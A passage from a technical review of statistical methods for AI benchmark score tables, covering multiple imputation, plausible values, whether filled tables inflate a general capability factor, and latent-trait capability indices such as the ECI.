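A filled table can also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose an analyst wants the average score on a benchmark for a large population of models. The table lists 100 of these models, but only 25, chosen at random, have scores. Those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With no other information, the standard error of the average is 10/√25, or 2 points.

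If the analyst fills the 75 gaps with the average of the 25 scores, the standard deviation of the column falls to 4.9 points. The usual formula for 100 measurements then gives a standard error of 0.5 points, a quarter of the correct value.

Analysts can restore the lost spread by filling each gap with a random draw from its posterior distribution instead of the mean. In this example, they would draw from a bell curve with the average and standard deviation of the 25 scores. The column's standard deviation then returns to about 10 points. The usual formula now gives a standard error of 1 point, still half the correct value, because it counts the 75 randomly drawn scores as data.

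Multiple imputation fixes this by repeating the exercise. The analyst fills the table m times with new random draws, runs the same analysis on each completed table, and combines the results with rules that Rubin published in 1987. *Beyond screen time* (2026), a study of pupils' digital skills, sets them out as follows:

- The combined estimate is the average of the m estimates.
- W is the average of their m squared standard errors.
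- B is the variance of the m estimates around their average, with m − 1 in the denominator.
- The total variance is T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B, and the standard error is its square root.

In the example, W is 1, and B depends on how the analyst draws the missing scores. The 25 observed scores leave the population average uncertain by 2 points, so in each round the analyst should first draw a plausible average and then draw the 75 missing scores around it. B is then about 3. With a very large number of tables, T is 4 and the standard error is the correct 2 points. With 20 tables, the standard error is 2.04 points. If the analyst uses the same average in every round, B is only 0.75 and the standard error is 1.3 points. Rubin called imputation "proper" only if it includes uncertainty about the imputation model's own parameters.

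In a score matrix, this means drawing new factors for the models and benchmarks in each round before adding noise to individual cells. Independent noise in each cell wouldn't reflect an error shared by a whole column, such as a misjudged benchmark difficulty.

The ten completed tables that BenchPress averages can't serve as multiple imputations, because ten starting points could all lead to the same solution even if there were very little data. BenchPress's prediction intervals wouldn't be enough either, because they describe one cell at a time and don't show how errors in different cells are correlated.

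Draws also make it easy to get a mean percentage from a method that works in logits, because the analyst can convert each draw to a percentage and average the results.

### Why accuracy tests favour smooth tables

Random draws do worse than best guesses in the usual test with hidden scores. If a score has conditional variance v, the expected squared error is v for the best guess and 2v for a random draw, because the true score and the draw both vary around the same mean. If BenchPress's errors followed a bell curve, replacing its predictions with draws would raise its median absolute error from 4.6 points to about 6.5, even though the filled table would have a more realistic spread.

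Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025), in *How to rank imputation methods?*, criticise benchmark studies of imputation for this reason. Choosing methods by squared error, they argue, favours tables in which variables are too strongly related, which biases later estimates. They propose judging a method by the whole distribution it draws from, using the energy score:

½ × average distance between two draws − average distance between a draw and the true value

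A higher energy score is better. Suppose the missing value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A method that always enters the mean has an average score of −0.80, because its draws are identical and the first term is therefore zero. A method that draws from the correct curve has an average score of −0.56. The energy score thus ranks the two methods in the opposite order from squared error.

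### Plausible values

Educational researchers use a version of multiple imputation in which the missing quantity is a pupil's ability, and they call the draws plausible values. PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, reports ten per pupil (*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, 2026), while the digital-skills data in *Beyond screen time* have five.

The draws combine the pupil's answers with the distribution of ability among pupils with the same background. The answers enter through a model of how likely a pupil of given ability is to answer each question correctly. *Small area estimation using multiple imputation in three-parameter logistic models* (2022) represents the distribution as a bell curve whose centre depends on the background variables. Plausible values are meant for estimating averages and differences between groups. They would make poor marks for individuals, because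 two pupils with identical answers could get different values by chance or because of their backgrounds.

For AI, an analyst could draw 20 capability values for each model and run the later analysis once with each set of draws. This restores the spread of capability and carries its uncertainty into the result. The pull on models with few scores remains, because the draws scatter around the same shrunken estimate. In the example with a true factor of 2 and two scores, they would scatter around 1.3 on average.

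*Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) found this pattern in simulated tests, where plausible values were too high for people below the average and too low for people above it. The bias was three to four times as large when the test had a reliability of 0.80 as when it had 0.94. The multiplier predicts almost the same ratio, 3.3, because the pull is proportional to one minus the reliability (0.20 versus 0.06). The simulation can't fully separate this pull from errors caused by a mismatch between the imputation and the later analysis.

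### Matching the imputation to the later analysis

That mismatch can bias a result even when the draws have the right variance. Suppose the log of a model's price rises by 1 for each standard deviation of capability, and an analyst wants to estimate this slope. Each model has two scores, so the multiplier is 0.66, which is also the variance of the best guesses of capability. Their covariance with log price is also 0.66, so regressing log price on them gives the correct slope, 0.66/0.66 = 1.

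Now the analyst replaces the best guesses with draws based only on the benchmark scores. The added noise raises the variance to 1 but is unrelated to price, so the covariance stays at 0.66 and the slope falls to 0.66, a worse result than before the variance was restored. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) derives the same factor for plausible values in educational tests, where a regression of true ability on a draw has a slope equal to the reliability.

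Analysts can fix this by including price when they make the draws. A model that costs more than its two scores would suggest should then get somewhat higher draws, because price carries some information about capability. The draws then have the right relation to price as well as the right variance, and the slope returns to 1.

In general, the imputation should use every variable in the later analysis, including its outcome. For a capability trend, that includes release dates. Because different analyses use different variables, one set of completed tables won't suit every purpose. Draws that use price are right for studying prices but would be a poor basis for a leaderboard, because a model could rank higher for being expensive.

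### Capability estimates in a price index

Zhu's price index has this mismatch. It is meant to measure how fast AI became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for improvements in the models. Zhu regressed the log of each model's posted price on its capability and the month, so that the month effects track the price of a fixed level of capability.

He estimated capability with a curve that relates the logit of each score to the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The standard errors ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. Following his preregistered plan, he drew 20 plausible values for each model, calculated the index for each set, and combined the results with Rubin's rules.

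The draws used only benchmark scores, and Zhu acknowledges that leaving out price weakens the estimated relation between price and capability. At the median, the slope was 0.61 times the slope he got by treating the capability estimates as exact. A weaker slope also makes quality-adjusted prices fall more slowly, because the index adjusts less for each improvement in capability.

As an alternative, he used regression calibration, which replaces each capability estimate with its expected true value. This again shrinks the estimates, and the result depends on the prior, which here is the value he pulled them toward. As priors, he tried the average of models first priced in the same month, a straight-line trend over time, and the average of all models.

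| Treatment of capability | Yearly fall in log price | 95% interval | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 plausible values per model | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 40% |
| Calibration toward the average for the month | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 | 53% |
| Calibration toward a trend | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.09 | 55% |
| Calibration toward the average of all models | 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.96 | 47% |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 | 59% |

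Calibrating toward one overall average gives a slower fall than letting the average change over time, probably because the single average pulls newer models down and older ones up, which hides some of the improvement.

The most elaborate treatment is not necessarily the most accurate, and Zhu says he doesn't know which one is correct. Random error in a predictor normally flattens its slope, so calibration toward the monthly average should have made the estimated fall in price at least as fast as in the uncorrected estimates, but it was slower. The intervals overlap widely, but the errors in capability may not be the simple random errors that calibration assumes.

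The extra uncertainty from the draws seems to matter less than this choice. In an earlier version of the index, differences between the 20 draws accounted for a median of only 4.9% of the variance of the index's monthly movements. An analyst could therefore report a nearly correct standard error around a badly biased estimate.

Plausible values also don't account for uncertainty in the capability scale itself. Zhu used ten benchmarks to link older and newer models, and six of them seemed to work differently for models released in different years, possibly because the questions had leaked into training data. Refitting the scale without these six barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but the yearly fall in log price shrank to 0.34 with plausible values, 0.35 with calibration toward the monthly average and 0.38 with estimates treated as exact. All 20 draws used the same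 ten linking benchmarks, so comparing them couldn't have revealed this problem.

### Evidence from opinion surveys

In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that predict missing survey answers well also give good results in a later analysis. In their main comparison, they sampled 500 respondents for each of 140 questions from American opinion surveys, deleted half of the answers and filled them in again. They then regressed political ideology on the completed answers and compared the slope with the one from all respondents who had answered the question.

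Every imputation method could use ideology, the outcome of the later regression, so the mismatch in Zhu's draws didn't arise here. The table shows how often the 95% interval for the slope contained the reference value, which should be about 95% of the time.

| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping respondents with a missing answer | 96% | 91% | 89% |
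| Multiple imputation by predictive mean matching | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Multiple imputation with decision trees | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Language model gpt-oss-120b, shown 100 similar respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 86% | 51% | 80% |

Predictive mean matching fills a gap with the real answer of a respondent whose predicted answer is similar. It was the only method tested that drew new parameters for its imputation model each time, as proper multiple imputation requires. Entering the most common answer among similar respondents gives one fixed value with no measure of its uncertainty. The intervals from this method missed the reference value about half the time when answers were missing at random.

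The decision-tree method scored best at predicting individual answers when they were missing completely at random or missing at random, yet its intervals were among the less reliable. Across ten methods, the rank correlation between this prediction score and the accuracy of the slope was 0.83 when answers were missing at random, but 0.01 when they were missing not at random. In some conditions, users can therefore pick good methods with prediction tests, but they can't tell whether those conditions hold unless they know why the data are missing.

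Holtdirk and colleagues also compared 84 ways of prompting one language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ranking of prompting methods by prediction accuracy correlated only weakly, at most 0.32, with their ranking by the quality of the later analysis. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.6 or 0.7 because of random variation between questions. Prediction accuracy was a better guide with a smaller model, so the size of the mismatch depends on which model generates the answers.

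Biased estimates, as well as too little random variation, caused bad intervals. When the researchers repeated the test 100 times for two questions with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the intervals were wide enough for the variation between samples, but many were in the wrong place. More draws from the same model wouldn't have corrected the bias.

In the surveys, filling the gaps was often little better than dropping incomplete rows. When answers were missing at random, the median error in the slope was 0.047 with predictive mean matching and 0.046 with incomplete rows dropped. Analysts can rarely drop incomplete rows from benchmark tables, because almost no model has a complete row. The surveys were also much easier to fill, since only one question at a time had gaps and respondents' background information was complete. In a benchmark table, most of the scores an analyst would use to fill one column are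 missing too.

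## Whether a filled table exaggerates a single general capability

Filling a table can also change how many abilities seem to explain the scores. A rank-2 method computes all of a model's missing scores from just two numbers. If an analyst then runs a principal component analysis (PCA) on the completed table and finds two strong components, the finding is partly circular, because the method built two components into the scores it filled in. Those scores can make up most of the table, as in the filtered BenchPress matrix, where 77% of the cells are empty. BenchPress's own predictions can have up to three components, since it adds each model's average to two fitted factors.

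### How filling raises correlations

In this made-up case, eight models have a mathematics score, but only models A to D have a coding score.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding, true | Coding, filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 35 (measured) |
| B | 40 | 55 | 55 (measured) |
| C | 60 | 45 | 45 (measured) |
| D | 60 | 65 | 65 (measured) |
| E | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| F | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| G | 60 | 45 | 55 |
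| H | 60 | 65 | 55 |

Among models A to D, those with 40 in mathematics average 45 in coding, and those with 60 average 55. These averages are the best available guesses for the other four models' coding scores, and they are right on average. But the four guesses lie exactly on a line, so the correlation between mathematics and coding rises from 0.45 in the true scores to 0.58 in the filled table. If only four of sixteen models had coding scores, the correlation would rise to 0.71, and the first component of the two standardised columns would explain 85% of the variance, up from 72% in the true scores.

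Not every method raises correlations. Filling all four gaps with the coding average of 50 would lower the correlation to 0.32. Correlations rise with methods that predict one score from another, as all the accurate methods do. *Comparison of Data Imputation Techniques and their Impact* (2008) reports such an increase in data unrelated to AI, where the first component was 6% higher in the imputed data than in the actual data.

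Filling can also hide an ability. Suppose one ability accounts for 70% of the variance in every benchmark, two others for 10% each, and noise for the last 10%. Suppose also that a rank-2 method recovers the strongest ability and one of the weaker ones perfectly, but misses the other. With 23.3% of the cells measured, the two recovered abilities make up 94% of the variance in the filled table, compared with 80% of the true variance. The missed ability can affect the covariance of two benchmarks only through models that have measured scores on both. If the gaps are random, that is about 5% of the models, so its effect on the covariance shrinks to about a twentieth of its true size. Adding independent random noise to the filled cells would restore the lost variance but not the missing ability.

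### The evidence that real scores have rank 2

Zeng and Papailiopoulos have two arguments for rank 2 that don't depend on analysing a completed table. They hid some of the published scores and predicted them with Soft-Impute at different ranks. The median percentage error was lowest at rank 2, on both raw scores and logits, and rose at higher ranks. Rank 2 also did best on logits when they learned the factors from older models and predicted the scores of newer ones.

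This test checks predictions against real scores that were hidden, so it isn't circular. But the number of factors that predicts best with the available data may be smaller than the number of abilities. A third factor would add 217 numbers to estimate from the same 2,604 scores. An ability that matters for only a few benchmarks would also barely change the median error.

The version of Soft-Impute they used may also favour low ranks, because it keeps each component at full strength, including its noise. *Multiple imputation for continuous variables using a Bayesian principal component analysis* (2014) notes that the closest low-rank approximation to noisy data is not necessarily the best estimate of the signal, and describes a method that shrinks each component according to how much of its variance is signal. With such shrinkage, a weak third component might improve the predictions instead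 of making them worse.

The other argument uses parts of the table with no gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the largest groups of models that all had scores on the same benchmarks, and applied PCA to each group:

| Models | Benchmarks | Most components possible | Variance explained by the first | Variance explained by the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
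| 7 | 10 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These figures use no filled cells, so they are good evidence that benchmark scores move together, but weaker evidence that two factors are enough for 133 benchmarks. The group with many models has only four benchmarks, and the group with 13 benchmarks has only six models. Six models allow at most five components once the columns are centred, so two components would explain 40% of the variance even if all five were equally strong. With unrelated random scores, the top two would explain a little over 60% on average, because some components come out larger by chance. The real figure of 95.9% is well above that, but six models are too few to show many separate abilities.

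The sub-tables are also better evidence for one large component than for exactly two. The second component adds between 6 and 13 percentage points. The researchers describe centring the columns but not rescaling them, so benchmarks with widely spread scores probably count for more.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpret the two factors using the completed table. All 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign on the first factor, between 0.042 and 0.097, where equal loadings would each be 0.087. Frontier models score highest on this factor and small or old models score lowest, so they call it general capability. But a benchmark with the minimum of eight measured scores has 76 filled ones, so its loading mostly reflects the filling method.

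They checked this factor against the measured scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. Filling therefore probably didn't create the general pattern, although the models' positions on the factor still came from the filled table. The check doesn't show how strong the factor is, and they report no similar check for the second factor.

### Release date as a source of correlation

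Even in a table with no gaps, benchmarks can correlate strongly just because newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise by one unit a year, and models released at the same time vary around that trend with a standard deviation of one unit, independently on each benchmark. Among models released at the same time, the correlation between the two scores is zero. Among models with release dates spread evenly over six years, it is 0.75, and over one year it is 0.08. With five such benchmarks over six years, the first principal component would explain 80% of the variance, even though release date is the only thing linking the scores.

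Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small difference suggests a common cause but doesn't identify it. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from a wide range of release dates, such as METR's time horizons, tend to correlate more strongly with each other, especially if their coverage is sparse. Fiction.liveBench covers a much shorter period, so it may well rank its models differently from other tests. Epoch AI also says that a wide range of release dates helps explain some of the high correlations on benchmarks where current models differ, such as FrontierMath.

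Filling a staircase table adds to the effect. In the six-model example, the two models with scores on both benchmarks are one release apart, while the completed table compares the benchmarks across all six releases. The higher correlation mostly reflects progress over time. It may still be correct, because old models would do badly on new tests, but it is little help to a buyer who wants to know whether, among this month's models, the one that is better at mathematics is also better at coding.

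### The general factor in tables without filled cells

Two studies from 2026 avoid the circularity by using only models with complete rows, and both also try to remove the effect of release date.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrowed the idea of a general factor from research on human intelligence, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. He reports 42% coverage, although his count of 246 scores in 546 cells gives 45%. The missing scores form the usual staircase pattern.

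He filled none of the missing scores. He calculated each correlation from the models that had scores on both benchmarks, requiring at least five. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, averaging 0.82. He ran PCA on the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, and on the 22 with scores on the first four. The first component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks and 93% on four. He tested how much the component's direction changed when he left out one model at a time, but he didn't test any other way of handling the gaps. His results therefore describe about half the models and a third of the benchmarks in his table.

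Krakauer then divided the models into four periods:

| Period | Models with four scores | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

He attributes the rise to developers all taking the same approach of building larger models with more data, and the fall to specialisation, including reasoning models and tool use. The last figure comes from only four models, and he says that four can't confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 77% uses more models, but still compares only seven with seven. A single correlation of 0.90 from eight models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98. The average correlation on four benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73, well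 inside that range. Averaging several correlations narrows the interval only somewhat, because they all come from the same few models.

Saturation could also explain part of the fall. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. When most models score near the top of a test, their scores differ less and noise accounts for more of the differences, which lowers correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. When Krakauer pooled the models instead, adding them in order of release, the first component on four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

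To remove the effect of time, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the analysis on the differences from the line. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks, and all correlations remained positive. So in his data, release date inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it.

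He also argues that models trade some skills off against others, because seven of the ten correlations became negative after he removed the first component. Most of this pattern follows arithmetically from the removal. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and a model that is above average on some must be below average on others. With equal variances, the average correlation would have to be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. However, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that each pair shares something besides general capability.

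*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) had more complete rows. It used a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests all models with the same set-up. The snapshot had 421 usable configurations (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two) and 12 benchmarks, four of them based on professional work or multi-step tool use. The main analysis used only the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance in those scores.

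His date adjustment works much like Krakauer's. He regressed each standardised benchmark on release date, rescaled the residuals and refitted the factors. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold he had set in advance, and its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. With one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the drop was 24.1 points, but from a higher starting share of 90.2%.

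Zhu warns that the adjustment removes real progress along with any effect of release date alone, because later models are better partly due to improved data and training. The adjusted share therefore measures how strongly abilities correlate among models of about the same age, not how much of the original factor was spurious.

Dropping incomplete rows left Zhu with the 96 configurations on which Artificial Analysis had run the newer professional tests, and he limits his conclusions to them. He had planned to compare his results with those from two standard treatments of missing data, one of them multiple imputation, but put this off for lack of space. The comparison would have directly tested whether filling changes the size of the general factor.

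### Components and common factors

The percentages above don't all measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) distinguishes principal components from the latent factors used in psychology. PCA finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and continues until it has explained all the variance. Kearns calls this "greedy". PCA doesn't separate out measurement error. A latent factor model divides each score into a part due to abilities shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark, including error, and counts only the shared part towards the factors.

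If four benchmarks all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the total variance. A model with one common factor explains the same correlations by attributing half of each benchmark's variance to the factor and half to the benchmark's own peculiarities and error. The factor then accounts for 50% of the total variance and 100% of the common variance. All three figures correctly describe the same data. Zhu reports a share of common variance, which would be 100% if he had fitted the single factor that his own test supports, so he calculated it after extracting three factors.

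Using latent factors doesn't avoid the problem with filled tables. If a method filled three-quarters of the cells in the four-benchmark example with perfect estimates of the shared part, those cells would contain no error. The correlations would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the common factor's share of total variance from 50% to 80%, so the model would greatly overstate the benchmarks' reliability.

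Kearns also argues that in language models the dominant factor largely stands in for model size. He used results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which tests open models whose parameter counts are usually public. His statistical model lets size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, with room for error. It fits better than ordinary latent factor models by measures that penalise complexity, and it predicts scores on new types of task better than the PCA approach of Ruan and colleagues. According to Zhu's summary, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Size, like release date, can therefore produce part of a general factor in a complete table, and filling in missing scores would add to that factor.

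### Whether there is a second dimension

The best-known candidate for a second dimension comes from a filled table. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Burnham analysed the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, keeping benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. He filled the gaps by nearest neighbours, replacing each missing score with an average over the five most similar cases and giving closer ones more weight. He did this on the logit scale for scores between 0 and 1, then ran PCA.

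The first component of Burnham's table explained about half the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. This is far below Krakauer's 90%, so a filled table doesn't always have an overwhelming general factor. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Burnham's table had many more kinds of benchmark and a narrower range of dates.

The second component had positive weights for computer-use and office tasks and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham compared the components with those in random data of the same shape, a check known as parallel analysis, and found the second only borderline significant.

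His method of filling the gaps could have strengthened this component. If the models most similar to a Claude model were other Claude models, the method would copy its missing scores largely from its own family, making the family look more distinctive than it is. A stricter check would delete the same cells from the random data and fill them the same way before comparing. Epoch AI describes the comparison only as random data of the same shape.

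The second factor of Zeng and Papailiopoulos is similar in some ways, as it also has Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 near one end and competition mathematics at the other. This somewhat supports Burnham's finding, but both tables are filled, and they share some data because Zeng and Papailiopoulos took scores from Epoch AI. Their factor may also partly reflect the age of the tests, since the mathematics tests are AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, while the other end includes older coding tests such as MBPP+.

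Tests on complete rows don't confirm a second factor. Krakauer ran parallel analysis on seven sets of models and benchmarks, and it supported one factor every time. Zhu got the same result on his 96 configurations. But only a strong factor passes this test. Zhu's second component had an eigenvalue of 0.91, which means it accounted for 0.91 times the variance of one benchmark, and it needed more than 1.57 to pass.

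A prediction test can detect weaker structure. Zhu predicted each of the four professional benchmarks from the other 11, using either a simple average of the scores or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead lowered the squared error by 0.037 on standardised scores (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) and also predicted most of the other benchmarks better. The advantage held for two linear methods but reversed for two methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall. There is probably some real structure beyond a single capability, but it is small, and these data don't show how many dimensions it has.

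Finding one large factor also doesn't show that a single ability causes it. Burnham contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves performance on every task, with a "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world. He treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

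### How to measure the exaggeration

Researchers could measure the effect of filling by starting with tables whose true structure they know. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025) describes such a test for university grades. It generates complete tables from known student abilities and course difficulties, and records the share of variance that the first component explains. It then deletes grades so that they are missing at random, and checks whether imputation distorts that share.

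For AI benchmarks, the test would need tables with staircase gaps, built from one, two, three or more true abilities. If analysts also found two factors after BenchPress filled tables built from five abilities, then finding two in the real table it completed would be weak evidence of how many abilities there are. Someone could run a version of the test on real scores by deleting 77% of the cells in Zhu's 96 complete rows in a realistic pattern, filling them again, and measuring how far the first component's share moves from 79.4%.

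## Estimating capability without filling the table

The false precision and circularity described in the last two sections arise when an analyst treats filled cells as scores. A latent-trait model, such as the one behind the ECI, avoids this by estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the measured cells and leaving the others empty.

### The curve and the fit

Ho and colleagues use the S-shaped curve described earlier, but give each benchmark its own slope:

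score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability around 50%. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model's capability must rise by about 35 ECI points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but by only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range.

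To fit the curve, Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores over the 1,324 measured cells. They work with percentages, which avoids the logit's problems near 100%. Like BenchPress, they add a penalty on the squares of the estimated numbers, with a weight of 0.1.

Ho and colleagues drop models with three or fewer scores. When they relaxed this rule, the estimates stayed similar overall, but more models got surprisingly high or low capability estimates. Even four scores can provide little information if they are all 99%, because they can't show how far a model's capability is above the benchmarks' difficulty. Epoch AI has since tightened the rule for the ECI, and a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

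### Fixing the scale

The scores depend only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so the analyst has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1 should then score 73% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5, with an estimated capability of 2.65, should score 93%. This leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores available for each. Choosing a different benchmark made little difference to the results.

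The ECI stretches and shifts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In the 2025 estimates, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81. Using that figure, one original unit equals about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4, at 1.60, gets an ECI of 125. Epoch AI cautions that an ECI value is meaningful only when compared with other models' values, and that equal steps in ECI may not be equal steps in anything else people care about.

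The current ECI keeps the same curve but fits it with Bayesian methods. Capabilities and difficulties can lie anywhere between −50 and 50 on a raw scale, with no value favoured in advance. The difficulties must add up to zero, which replaces WinoGrande as the fixed point. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks near the ends of the curve. A benchmark with 10 points of noise at an expected score of 50% has 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

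This fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI rescales each set so that the two reference models score 130 and 150, then reports each model's average score and a 90% interval. The two reference models therefore have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

### Linking old and new models

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index can compare two models that never took the same benchmark. In the six-model example, models 1 and 6 have no test in common, but models 3 and 4 took both tests, so the index correctly places model 6 five units above model 1. Comparisons over longer periods may need a chain of benchmarks, each sharing models with the next.

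Deleting models 3 and 4 breaks the chain. Models 1 and 2 still have logits of −1 and 0 on the old benchmark, and models 5 and 6 have logits of 0 and 1 on the new one. If both slopes are 1 and the old benchmark has its true difficulty of 1, all of these solutions fit the four scores perfectly:

| How much harder the new benchmark is | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units (the truth) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
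| 0 units | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −3 units (it is easier) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The four scores determine only the differences within each pair.

A program with a penalty will still return a single answer. If the penalty on capabilities and difficulties is very light, the answer is the solution with the smallest sum of their squares among all those that fit. Models 1 and 2 then get capabilities of −0.67 and 0.33, and models 5 and 6 get −0.33 and 0.67. The newer pair appears only 0.33 units better on average, although the true gap is 4 units, and model 5 ranks below model 2. If the penalty applied only to capabilities, the two pairs would have the same average, so the estimates would show no progress between them. The fit to the scores would be almost perfect in either case, so checking it would not reveal the error.

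The priors in the current ECI would handle this case better. With both slopes still fixed at 1, the 90% interval for the difference in difficulty would run from about −90 to about 90 raw units, making it obvious that the data can't determine the difference. However, the ECI's rescaling could hide part of this uncertainty. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were on opposite sides of a weak link, the gap between them would still be exactly 20 points by definition. The uncertainty would affect the size of an ECI point, and so the other models' scores.

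In real tables, links are more often weak than missing. A chain of four links, each with a standard error of 0.3 units and different shared models, has a combined standard error of 0.6. Ho and colleagues mainly use data from 2023 onwards because they have scores for only a handful of earlier models. When they included those models, the estimated gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was about 0.6 units, compared with about 1.0 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Many people had thought the earlier jump was more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later jump may have felt smaller because there were many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they also suggest that sparse data make their estimates for the early models especially unreliable.

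### What "no imputation" means

The fit doesn't use any values for the empty cells, but the fitted curve implies a score for each of them. In the full six-model example, a capability of 5 and a difficulty of 1 imply that model 6 would score 98.2% on the old benchmark, the same value as in a correctly filled table. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve that shows the expected score at any ECI. For example, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone has tested it.

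The latent-trait model shares the main assumption of the low-rank methods. On the logit scale, its predicted score is slope × capability − slope × difficulty, so the table of predicted scores has rank 2 at most, and rank 1 once each benchmark's average is subtracted. The model also assumes that the gaps are ignorable, so it would overrate model 4 in the example of withheld results, just as the filling methods do.

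The difference is that the implied values don't count as data. If an analyst used them to fill the other 5,478 cells in Ho and colleagues' table, then refitted the same curve without a penalty, the capability estimates wouldn't change, because the filled cells would lie exactly on the curve. But the table would seem to hold five times as many scores, and the usual formulas would give standard errors roughly a fifth of the correct size.

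The accuracy of the implied values depends on the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation it did about as well as the S-shaped curve, with both having a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 10 points. But the two can disagree about empty cells far from the measured ones. The straight line gives a sufficiently strong model exactly 100% on an old test, and it can't separate two models that both get full marks.

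### New benchmarks and duplicated ones

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve near 0%, where a large change in difficulty barely changes the expected score.

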